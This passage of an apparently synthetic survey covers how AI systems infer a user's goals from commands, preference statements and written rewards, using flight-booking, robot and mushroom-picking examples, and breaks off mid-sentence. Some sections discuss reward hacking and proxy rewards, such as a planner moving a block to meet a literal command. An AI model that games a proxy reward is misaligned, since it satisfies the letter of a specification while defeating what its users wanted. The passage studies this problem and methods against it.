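# Learning a user's goals from mixed instructions, preference statements and reward feedback

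## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Reward learning is the study of how an AI system can infer what a person wants from what they say and do, when nobody has written the goal down in full. It overlaps with instruction following, the problem of turning a request into the right action, because the same sentence can be both a request and evidence about the user's goals. Suppose a user tells a flight-booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If the screen lists one JetBlue flight, the assistant can book it. The sentence is also weak evidence about what to book next month, since it has several possible explanations. The user may like JetBlue, may dislike cheap flights and have chosen JetBlue because its fare was the highest on the list, or may have wanted that flight for its arrival time and mentioned the airline only to identify it.

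*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model that treats such a sentence as both an order and a clue to the user's tastes. Requests are usually incomplete. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators, asked to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface, conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

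### What a user can signal

Speech is one of several sources of evidence about a goal. The table lists the main kinds, with a flight-booking example of each.

| Signal | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (or command) | An utterance that says what to do in the present context, meaning the situation and the options available when the user speaks | "Book the 9:40 to Boston" |
| Preference description | An utterance that says what the user values, beyond the present context | "I hate changing planes" |
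| Evaluative feedback | Praise, punishment or a score for what the system did | "Good choice", or 8 out of 10 |
| Demonstration | The user does the task as an example to follow | The user books a flight while the assistant records it |
| Correction | The user changes what the system did into something better | The user keeps the outbound flight and swaps the return |
| Comparison | The user ranks two or more options or attempts | "This itinerary over that one" |

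These signals refer to different things. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a number assigned to a stretch of behaviour, and a description as a value assigned to features, which applies wherever those features occur. A demonstration doesn't refer to anything the system did, whereas a correction must improve on the system's own attempt. Comparisons also need a reference point, which can be another attempt, a benchmark or a human expert, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An assistant that no longer has a record of which flight it booked can therefore still learn from "I hate changing planes", but not from "good choice".

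People mix these forms when nobody tells them which to use. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes of unknown value. The other player could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of rounds and descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%. Only 6% contained a message about what the learner should have done, which is a command given after the fact. That figure is low partly because spelling out a whole route is harder than naming a good colour. Commands are probably far more common when the choice is among three flights, because naming the right one is easy.

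### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

A request is ambiguous if it has more than one reading, and underspecified if it leaves out something needed to choose the right behaviour. "The JetBlue flight" is ambiguous if the screen lists two of them. If it lists only one, the instruction is clear, but it is still underspecified as a guide to next month's booking.

Papers differ in what they call "underspecified". *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, reserves the term for requests that nobody can carry out without the missing information. By that definition, the JetBlue request is not underspecified when the screen lists only one JetBlue flight, because the assistant can book it without asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, call a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user means to pose, and underspecified when the problem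 is clear but a fact about the case is missing. They consider a missing fact harder to notice than an ambiguity, because competing readings are present in the wording, whereas a model can fill a gap with an assumption and never mention it. In their logic puzzles with two facts missing, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. Their definition is too narrow for reward learning in one respect, because it covers only missing facts about the case, and the JetBlue request leaves out the user's own preferences.

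The distinction has practical consequences. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made parts of 48 computer tasks either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, they replaced the request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary, or named the file without saying what to produce. Over 20,160 runs, agents succeeded less often with missing information than with ambiguous information, whether the gap concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. But agents that stopped to ask a question received no reply, and an estimate of how they would have done with answers reverses the order for goals, with ambiguous goals leading to less success than missing ones. The lack of replies has less effect on the result for constraints. When constraints were unclear or absent, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the rules the user had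 in mind fell by 73.0.

### Reward functions and policies

A program that is to learn what a user wants needs some way to write it down. The usual device is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much the user wants them. In its simplest form, the program describes an option x by a list of numerical features φ(x), gives each feature a weight, and adds up the products:

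r(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … 

The preference weights θ are hidden numbers that represent how much each feature matters to the user. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used such weights in their 2004 paper *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example was driving, because a driver trades off many considerations and would struggle to write down how much each matters relative to the others.

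Suppose an assistant tracks two features: whether the airline is JetBlue (1 or 0) and the price on a scale from 0 to 1. One user is loyal to JetBlue and mildly dislikes paying more, with θ = (1, −0.5). Another ignores the airline and prefers expensive tickets, with θ = (0, 1).

| Flight | JetBlue | Price | Reward to the loyal user | Reward to the big spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
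| B | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Both users want flight A, for unrelated reasons. The linear form cannot express a preference for JetBlue only on short trips, whatever the two weights in this table are, unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each situation. Instead of learning rewards, an assistant could use imitation learning, which means copying the policy it sees in the user's past bookings. The argument for learning rewards is that the weights carry over to new choices. Once the assistant has a good estimate of θ, it can rank flights that no airline has offered before.

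A program can also turn a single instruction into a reward. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, describe systems that learn to score whether the world matches the goal in an instruction, then act to raise that score. This reward covers only the task in the instruction, whereas the weights θ are supposed to represent the user's reasons for giving it, so they should still apply after the task is done.

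### Bayes' rule and noisy choice

The assistant never sees θ. It can hold probabilities over the possible values and revise them as evidence D comes in. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to 1. P(θ) is the prior, the probability of θ before the evidence D, and P(θ | D) is the posterior, the probability after it. Suppose the loyal user and the big spender are equally likely at first, and the loyal user would say "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.8 and the big spender with probability 0.4. Hearing those words raises the probability that the speaker is the loyal user from 1/2 to 2/3.

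The rule needs a value for P(D | θ), the chance that a user with given weights would produce the evidence. For choices, most methods assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better options with exponentially higher probability but not always the best. The formula, known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule, is

p(x) ∝ exp(β r(x))

where β sets how reliable the choices are. For the loyal user, flight A has probability 52% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 5. At β = 0 all three flights are equally likely. Only differences in reward matter, so mistakes are common between near-equals and rare when one option is far better.

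Economists and computer scientists reached the same formula in different ways, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economic reading, the user always picks the best option, and the choice looks random because an observer cannot see everything the user sees. Early Bayesian work on reward learning treated the randomness as error. The two readings predict the same choices in the flight example but suggest different responses to an unexpected one. If the loyal user books flight C, the assistant should perhaps ignore the booking as a slip or look for a feature missing from its list, such as a friend on the same plane.

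### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they also characterised the large set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

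The flight table gives a small example of the difficulty. With β = 5, the loyal user picks flight A 96% of the time and the big spender picks it 79% of the time. Seeing someone pick A therefore raises the probability that they are the loyal user only from 50% to 55%. The assistant knows for certain which flight the user picked today but has learned almost nothing about why.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the causes of this underdetermination. One is that reward functions can differ only in their scale and zero point. State rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Another, trivial cause is that any behaviour is consistent with a person being indifferent to everything. Neither of these does much harm. The more serious cause is that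 behaviour in the situations observed so far may fit two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under the noisy-choice formula, an indifferent user would choose each option with equal probability, so a consistent pattern of choices does count against indifference. But choices alone cannot separate strong preferences from careful choosing, because doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

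A reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict badly when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust point out that anyone can reproduce observed behaviour exactly by taking the logarithm of the choice probabilities and calling the result a reward. But a reward learned for taking a certain turning may include the value of the street it led to, and it stays high after the street closes. Working methods address this by restricting the reward in advance, for example to a few features with fixed meanings. With such restrictions the approach can scale. The largest published application identified in the survey fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

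### Many contexts, one set of preferences

When evidence is thin, the remedy is to observe the same user in different situations. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any environment needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to recover a perfectly rational agent's reward, apart from its units. A booking assistant can't choose which flights airlines offer, but ordinary variety in those flights helps. Suppose that next month the user must choose between a JetBlue flight at price 0.3 and a Delta flight at 0.9. The loyal user almost always takes JetBlue, and the big spender takes it about 5% of the time. If the user takes JetBlue, the probability that the user is the loyal type rises from 55% to 96%.

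The general problem is a repeated version of this. A user has weights θ that stay the same and that the assistant cannot see. Contexts M₁, M₂, and so on arrive one at a time, each with its own options. In each context i the user gives a signal uᵢ, the assistant acts, and the posterior from the last round becomes the prior for the next:

P(θ | u₁, …, uᵢ) ∝ P(uᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) × P(θ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

When the signal is a sentence, the factor P(uᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) is a speaker model, which gives the probability that a user with given preferences would say that sentence in a given context. A poor speaker model makes the inferred preferences unreliable. For example, if the model assumes that only JetBlue loyalists say "JetBlue", the assistant will infer after a few bookings that the user is loyal to JetBlue, a loyalty the user may not have.

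An assistant succeeds if it chooses well in contexts it has not yet seen. Lin and colleagues measure this by held-out accuracy. They generate 1,000 random sets of three flights and count how often the best flight under the inferred weights is also the best under the true weights. Random guessing scores one third. Held-out accuracy is a better measure than whether the assistant books the right flight today, which it can do without learning anything. It is also less strict than requiring the exact value of θ.

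The assistant often cannot determine θ exactly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the task with four features, five possible weights for each, and five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The features and weights allow up to 625 settings of θ, but five three-way choices can produce only 243 different histories. Even an ideal reasoner must therefore sometimes remain unsure, and its recommendations do not always match the user's choice. The language models in the study did worse. Before the researchers trained it for the task, Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal reasoner's recommendations about as often as random guessing would.

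Both flight experiments simplify the user as well as the assistant. Lin and colleagues gave each human player a randomly drawn set of weights to act out, and the user in the later study is a program that always picks its best option. Real travellers mostly prefer cheaper flights, so an assistant could start with a better guess than these experiments allow. They also change their minds, which a model with one fixed θ cannot represent.

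## Treating a command or a written reward as the complete goal

The simplest way to get a goal from a command is to treat its words as the complete goal. An assistant asked for "the JetBlue flight" then aims only to book a JetBlue flight. Instruction-following research largely worked this way before language models, and much current work in which a language model writes the reward still does. Reinforcement learning has treated rewards this way for longer, with an engineer writing a reward function by hand and the agent maximising it exactly as written.

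### From words to actions or to a test of success

The most direct method maps words to actions. Researchers collect commands and the actions people took to carry them out, then train a model to produce action sequences for new commands. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) points out that this assumes the learner and the demonstrator move in the same way. The method also doesn't record the purpose of the actions. A model that has learned to go forward twice and turn left when given the command "go to the red room" has no basis for choosing another route when someone closes a door.

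Another method turns the command into a test that the world either passes or fails, and leaves the choice of actions to a planner. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, presented in 2018, use the reward

R(s) = 1 if s ∈ G, and 0 otherwise

where s is a state of the world and G is the set of states that fulfil the command. A parser builds the definition of G from the meanings of the words. A command to go to a red chair becomes near(the agent, the thing that is red and a chair). Because each word contributes its own piece, the parser can handle some new combinations. After training on six sentences about going to a green room or next to a block, it correctly sent a robot to a blue room, though the researchers had put the word "blue" in its starting vocabulary.

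The training data came from online workers, who saw three pairs of before-and-after pictures of a simulated home and wrote one command that fitted all three. The parser was not given the correct formula for each command. It accepted a candidate if the formula was false in every "before" picture and true in every "after" picture. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.82 with three pairs per command and 0.71 with one. With only one pair, if the agent happens to stop in the blue room, the parser can accept "be in the blue room" as the meaning of "go near the block". Varied contexts help here for the same reason that they help in inferring a traveller's tastes from bookings.

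The score of 0.82 also excludes 174 of the 2,211 commands, which the researchers removed because they were vague or wrong. With those commands included, the score was 0.64. Some of the removed commands were mistakes by workers who had looked at only one pair of pictures. But real users are vague too, and the cleaned test doesn't measure how well the parser handles vague commands.

A demonstration on a physical robot showed a different problem. A user told the robot to "get to the right of the block", and the researchers expected it to drive around the block. The planner's easier solution was to move the block until the robot was to the right of it. The parser had interpreted every word correctly, but the reward didn't include the user's assumption that the block would stay put because the command didn't state it.

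### AGILE: learning to recognise a completed command

Parsing requires a programmer to define "near" and "right of" in advance. AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), the 2018 system from Bahdanau and colleagues, learns the test of success from examples instead. It has two neural networks. The policy chooses actions, given a command c. The discriminator looks at a command and a state s and estimates the probability D(c, s) that the state fulfils the command. Training repeats four steps:

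1. The policy receives a command and acts.
2. At each moment it earns a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more.
3. The system gathers examples for the discriminator. Positive examples come from a fixed collection of commands paired with finished states, and negative examples are states that the policy has recently reached, paired with the command it was following.
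4. The system throws out the negative examples that the discriminator scores highest, then trains the discriminator on the rest.

Without the last step, the discriminator learns to reject states that fulfil the command, because a good policy reaches many such states and the method labels them as failures. The best setting discarded the top 75% of the negative examples. With less discarding, the policy learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

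The researchers first tested AGILE on 990 commands about a grid of coloured shapes, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. It succeeded 99.5% of the time, against 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward. When they kept a tenth of the commands out of training, it did as well on those as on the rest. AGILE reached 60% success with 8,000 examples and needed more than 100,000 for its best results.

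The block-building test is closer to the system's purpose, because nobody wrote a reward function for it. Its 36 commands describe shapes, as in "build an L-like shape from red blocks", and any position or rotation counts, so about 390 million final states are correct. AGILE was trained on 100,000 of them. The researchers took the best of ten training runs, judged 200 final states by eye and found the right shape in 58%. The figure was 92% when the grid held only four blocks, but fell to 24% when four blocks of another colour were added, mostly because the agent got stuck on blocks that were in the way.

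They also made the red squares in the grid immovable. Success on commands that mentioned red squares fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the policy further while keeping the discriminator frozen, and success rose to 69.3% without any new examples. The discriminator, which judges whether a command has been completed, carried over to the changed grid better than the policy did, although the recovery was only partial.

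Successors to both the parser and AGILE have moved towards ordinary language. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, note that AGILE's commands came from templates, and they train on 14,025 instructions that people wrote for routes through 61 real buildings. Instructions in the dataset average 29 words. Their learned reward depends on the state, the action and the text of the instruction. To get more training data, they generate extra descriptions of each recorded route. In their example, an agent goes to the kitchen and washes the dishes, which might also fit the instruction to clean the dishes on the dining table. The two descriptions are interchangeable for the recorded route, but they are different goals in a house with dirty dishes in both places.

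### The complete-command assumption

All these systems share an assumption, whether they use a parser or a neural network. Let u be the user's utterance, M the context, h the history of the interaction, and f the system's translation from words to a reward. The complete-command assumption is that

P(r | u, M, h) = 1 if r = f(u), and 0 otherwise.

The reward r depends only on the words, so the other available options, earlier conversations and the user's reasons for speaking cannot change it. Better training makes f more accurate about what words mean, but it can't supply what the words leave out. Williams and colleagues relax the assumption slightly, since their system uses the state of the world to work out which room is "the biggest room", but it uses that context only to identify what the phrase refers to.

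Benchmarks rarely expose the assumption that a command or written reward is the complete goal. When an agent must "go to the red door" in a simulated corridor, the designer has already decided what counts as success, each episode stands alone, and no user has a reason for wanting the agent there. AGILE's designers noticed that "above" was ambiguous in their grid: a block in the top right corner may or may not be above one in the bottom left. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that it meant directly adjacent. The training examples and the test both followed that decision, and no simulated user meant anything else, so an agent could score 100% without learning anything about anyone's preferences.

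Outside the benchmark, people usually have a reason for such a command. Suppose the red and blue doors both lead out of the building, and the user says "go to the red door" because it is nearer today. One possible reward gives 1 for standing at the red door. Another gives 1 for getting outside, minus 0.01 for each metre travelled.

| Day | Door | Distance | Reward for reaching the red door | Reward for getting outside |
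|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Red | 10 m | 1 | 0.9 |
| Today | Blue | 30 m | 0 | 0.7 |
| Tomorrow | Red | 30 m | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tomorrow | Blue | 10 m | 0 | 0.9 |

Both rewards favour the red door today, so the robot's success is no evidence of which one it has. They will favour different doors tomorrow, when the robot starts from the other end of the corridor. If the red door is locked, the robot still gets the full first reward for standing in front of it. The robot would need a speaker model to choose between the two readings.

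Treating a command as the complete goal makes a robot's behaviour predictable, and it is reasonable for a robot that only waits for orders, because the user can give a new command later. But the user then has to spell out every goal every time and foresee solutions like moving the block.

An agent can use a command without letting it define the goal. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that instructions are often incomplete, and use them only as hints in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The game gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right place. A separate network adds small rewards when the agent's actions seem to match an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". These added rewards are designed to leave the best policy unchanged, so a misread hint slows learning but does not replace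 the goal. Agents with hints completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, against 903 without. Someone still has to write the game's own reward, so the problem moves from the command to the reward function.

### Rewards written by hand

Whoever writes a reward checks it only in certain situations, even though it gives a score to everything and so looks more complete than a sentence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is building a flight-shopping assistant. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a weight of −1 on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a weight of −5 on stops, the assistant correctly picks the $7 nonstop flight, and Alice thinks she has finished.

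Alice forgot to include overnight flights in her written reward because leaving them out never made the assistant choose the wrong flight when she tested it. Suppose it must later choose between two nonstop flights, an overnight one at $6 and a daytime one at $8. The written reward gives them −6 and −8, so the assistant buys the overnight ticket. Alice's actual preferences give them −9 and −8, so she would have preferred the daytime flight.

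In standard test problems for this failure, the written reward omits or replaces part of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a pandemic simulator in which the written reward covers infections, the strictness of restrictions and how smoothly they change. The true reward also includes a political term, weighted as heavily as infections. In the paper's traffic simulator, the written reward uses vehicle speed in place of commuting time. Higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes, so the substitution looks reasonable.

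### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a written reward as evidence about what its author wants. Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let θ be the designer's true preference weights, θ̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ the training environment. An agent that follows θ̃ in M̃ will collect certain features on average, such as a number of steps on grass. Call that list φ̃. The likelihood is

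P(θ̃ | θ, M̃) ∝ exp(β θ·φ̃)

This is the noisy-choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with the options now being reward functions that the designer could have written. The score of each option is how much the designer would truly like the behaviour it produces in training. A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up exp(β θ·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer might have written. Computing Z exactly is impractical because each term requires solving a planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of possible rewards. Another works out how the agent would behave in training under the written reward, pretends that a human demonstrated that behaviour β times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

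The training environment limits what a robot can learn from the designer's written reward. In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the robot spends zero steps on lava whatever it does. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in θ·φ̃ and in every term of Z(θ), so its posterior is the same as its prior. Even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, the robot should treat that number as uninformative, because the designer had no reason to think about lava.

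Being uncertain is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose its posterior contains three equally likely lava weights: −10, 0 and 10. Their average is 0, so a planner that maximises expected reward will treat lava as neutral and cross it whenever that shortens the trip. The researchers instead use risk-averse planning. They draw a set of weights θᵢ from the posterior and choose the path with the highest value of

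Σₜ minᵢ θᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Each square on the path gets the lowest score that any sampled θᵢ gives it. In this example lava gets −10, so the robot goes around it. Choosing a single worst θᵢ for the whole path worked less well, because one sample then had to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once. The method also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest, even though it doesn't affect which path has the highest expected reward. Measuring features relative to average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

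In the experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the reward and planned cautiously entered lava squares substantially less often than robots that maximised the written reward. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. It also held when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, and one read it as the target. Every method did much worse when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target before considering the reward.

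These tests show that the inference works if designers behave as the model assumes, but not that designers do behave that way, because the researchers chose the written rewards themselves, some of them at random. The caution is also indiscriminate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

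### Asking the designer to compare rewards

Mindermann and colleagues developed that suggestion a year later. Inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in training, so the system can infer from Alice's weights that she likes the $7 nonstop flight, but not how she would rank the flights she rejected. In active inverse reward design, she chooses from a small set of candidate rewards. If there are two candidates and both ignore stops, one may lead to the $6 overnight flight and the other to the $8 daytime flight. When Alice picks the second, the system learns that she minds flying overnight more than paying $2 more.

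The system chooses the question with the largest expected information gain, which is

H[answer] − E(H[answer | true reward])

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the rewards that are still possible. The first term is high for questions whose answers are hard to predict. The second removes questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice would answer almost at random.

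In simulations with 100 flights and 20 features per flight, and in a navigation task, a series of as few as five small questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method. But when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the system assumed a simple weighted sum, it became confident and still chose badly. The answers all came from a program that followed the same noisy-choice rule the system assumed, so it is unknown how well real designers would answer. If a feature such as lava is missing from the training environment, questions about that environment can't reveal its weight, because the weight doesn't affect behaviour there.

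Newer methods get cautious behaviour without computing a posterior. Liu and colleagues assume only that the written reward R̃ has a correlation c with the true one in the situations that a known reference policy π₀ visits. Their agent then plans for the worst reward function that satisfies this condition. With the rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under π₀, the agent maximises

c · E[R̃] − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − E[R̃]²)

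where E[R̃] is the average written reward under the new policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's situations differ from those of π₀. If c = 1, the penalty disappears and the agent takes the written reward at face value. As c falls, departures from familiar behaviour cost more. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case results than a 2025 method that also penalises such departures, with competitive results on the true reward. But there is no principled way to choose c. The values that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing, so someone still has to judge how far to trust what the designer wrote.

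### Language models that write rewards

Language models now do much of the translation from words to rewards. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a model receives a task description and generates a reward function with adjustable weights and thresholds. Some systems revise the code based on how an agent trained on it behaves. In the basic formula, the task description is the only information about what the user wants, so this approach still assumes the command is complete, although language models translate it far better than earlier methods did.

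*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper, argues that such descriptions can replace hand-written rewards for teams of robots. Its example is an instruction that robots should work together efficiently without collisions, which it considers more expressive than any single score. The instruction is easier to write, but reward code must specify how much delay is worth a given reduction in collision risk. The instruction doesn't include that number, so the language model has to make one up.

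Some recent work expands the range of wishes a reward can express. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write rewards for agents with several subtasks. An ordinary reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express "pick up a different type of object from last time" if the state doesn't record the last object. The researchers added a separate reward for choosing the next subtask, which takes the previous one into account. In a kitchen game, among the rewards that still let the agent finish the job, 93% of the two-level rewards led to the requested chopping order, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones. Thirty people who watched videos from two of the test environments also rated the two-level agents higher for following the requested order. However, they were rating how well the behaviour matched a written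 specification, and the study didn't test whether that specification was what a user would have wanted.

Prompts given to deployed agents have the same gap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the prompt as a lossy projection of the user's intent, which the agent then optimises. The missing parts include unstated requirements and alternatives the user had already rejected without writing down why. How well an agent satisfies the prompt's text doesn't show whether it notices these gaps and asks about them.

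*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests whether more detailed descriptions of a goal produce better rewards. In simulators for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, Gemini 3 wrote reward code from either a realistic description of the goal or a very detailed one, which another language model had written from the true reward's code. The paper compares these rewards with those from its own method, EARS. Language models first choose a short list of features by consensus. A model then reads the same description and judges pairs of imagined outcomes, and the system fits weights to those judgements. The scores below measure how closely each reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matches the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

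| Goal | Description | Code written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risk | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: low health risk | Very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Traffic: high average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high average speed | Very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic: speed against safe distances | Realistic | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Traffic: speed against safe distances | Very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

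For the insulin goal, the model scored 0.16 without a description. With three runs per condition and large errors, this score can't be distinguished from its scores with descriptions. For the traffic goal, a description worked very well when the goal was average speed alone, but poorly when speed had to be balanced against safe distances.

On the insulin task, EARS started from the same text and did far better, so the text must have contained much of what was needed, and the model lost it when writing the code. Both methods failed on the second traffic goal. In all these tests, language models wrote the descriptions with access to the true reward or a summary of it. People describing their own goals have no such reference and would probably leave out more.

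## Instructions for now and descriptions of lasting preferences

A user who can't write down a complete reward can still give an instruction, such as "Book the 9:40 to Boston", or a preference description, such as "I hate changing planes". In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) formally model the difference between the two and ask when a helpful speaker would use each.

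The setting is mushroom picking. A guide knows what each feature of a mushroom is worth, but a tourist doesn't. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth 1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1. A mushroom's value is the sum of these two feature values, so of the nine kinds, spotted green is the best at 3 and striped blue the worst at −3. A patch contains three different kinds, which makes 84 possible patches, and the tourist picks one mushroom from it. The patch is the context M.

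### What a literal listener learns

An instruction names a kind of mushroom. Sumers and colleagues call it a partial policy, because it fixes the choice in patches where that kind grows and gives no guidance anywhere else. If the instruction u names mushroom a, a literal listener picks option x with probability

π(x | u, M) = 1 if x = a
π(x | u, M) = 0 if a is in the patch and x ≠ a
π(x | u, M) = 1/|M| if a is not in the patch

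where |M| is the number of options.

A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". It rules out every set of weights that contradicts it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest alone:

P(θ | u) ∝ P(θ) if u is true of θ, and 0 otherwise.

The listener then works out the average reward of each mushroom under the remaining weights and applies the noisy-choice rule:

π(x | u, M) ∝ exp(β E[θ·φ(x) | u])

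The paper sets β to 3. The listener initially treats each weight as equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so any feature that the guide hasn't mentioned has an average weight of 0.

Suppose the patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). A tourist told to take the spotted red one earns exactly 1. A tourist told "blue is −2" expects 0 from each red mushroom and −2 from the blue one. The three terms in the choice rule are then exp(0) = 1, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−6) ≈ 0.002, so the tourist picks each red mushroom about half the time, almost never picks the blue one, and earns 0.50 on average.

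The order reverses in later patches, where the warning about blue earns more than the instruction. Spotted red mushrooms grow in only a third of these patches, and elsewhere the tourist who heard the instruction picks at random. That tourist's average reward over all 84 patches is 0.25. The warning helps in the 63 patches that contain both a blue mushroom and one of another colour, and its average reward is 0.96.

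### The effect of the horizon

What a guide should say therefore depends on how many choices the tourist will make after hearing it. The paper calls this number the horizon, H, and uses it as a measure of autonomy. At H = 1 the guide watches over the only choice. At H = 10 the tourist makes nine more choices alone, in patches that the guide can't see. The guide values an utterance at

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

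For the patch above, the formulas give these values for four true things the guide could say:

| Utterance | This patch | Later patches | U at H = 2 | U at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 1.08 |

Of these four, the instruction is best when H = 1, and the warning about blue is best when H is 2 to 4. When H is 5 or more, the guide should talk about green, even though nothing green is growing in front of them. As the horizon lengthens, the paper's simulated speaker moves through the same topics.

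The advantage of instructions over descriptions at short horizons also depends on the number of options. With three mushrooms, naming one feature is often enough to single out the best, so descriptions do almost as well as instructions even at H = 1. With five or more, one feature often isn't enough, and the advantage of instructions is larger.

The model allows the guide only one sentence. A user who can speak before every choice is effectively always at H = 1, and so has little reason to describe anything except to avoid having to give the next instruction.

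### What people said to the tourists

To test the model, the researchers recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed the checks. Each person advised 28 tourists, who would visit the visible patch and then zero, one or three unseen ones. Participants could look up the value of every feature at any time. They chose advice from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out how the tourists did.

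The 99 people produced 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Instructions were more common at H = 1, and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. Most of the change came between H = 1 and H = 2, so whether the tourist would be alone at all seems to have mattered most. Individual habits varied a lot, but 93 people used both instructions and descriptions.

The researchers then gave these sentences to listeners that reason about why the speaker chose them. Such a pragmatic listener uses a speaker model in Bayes' rule:

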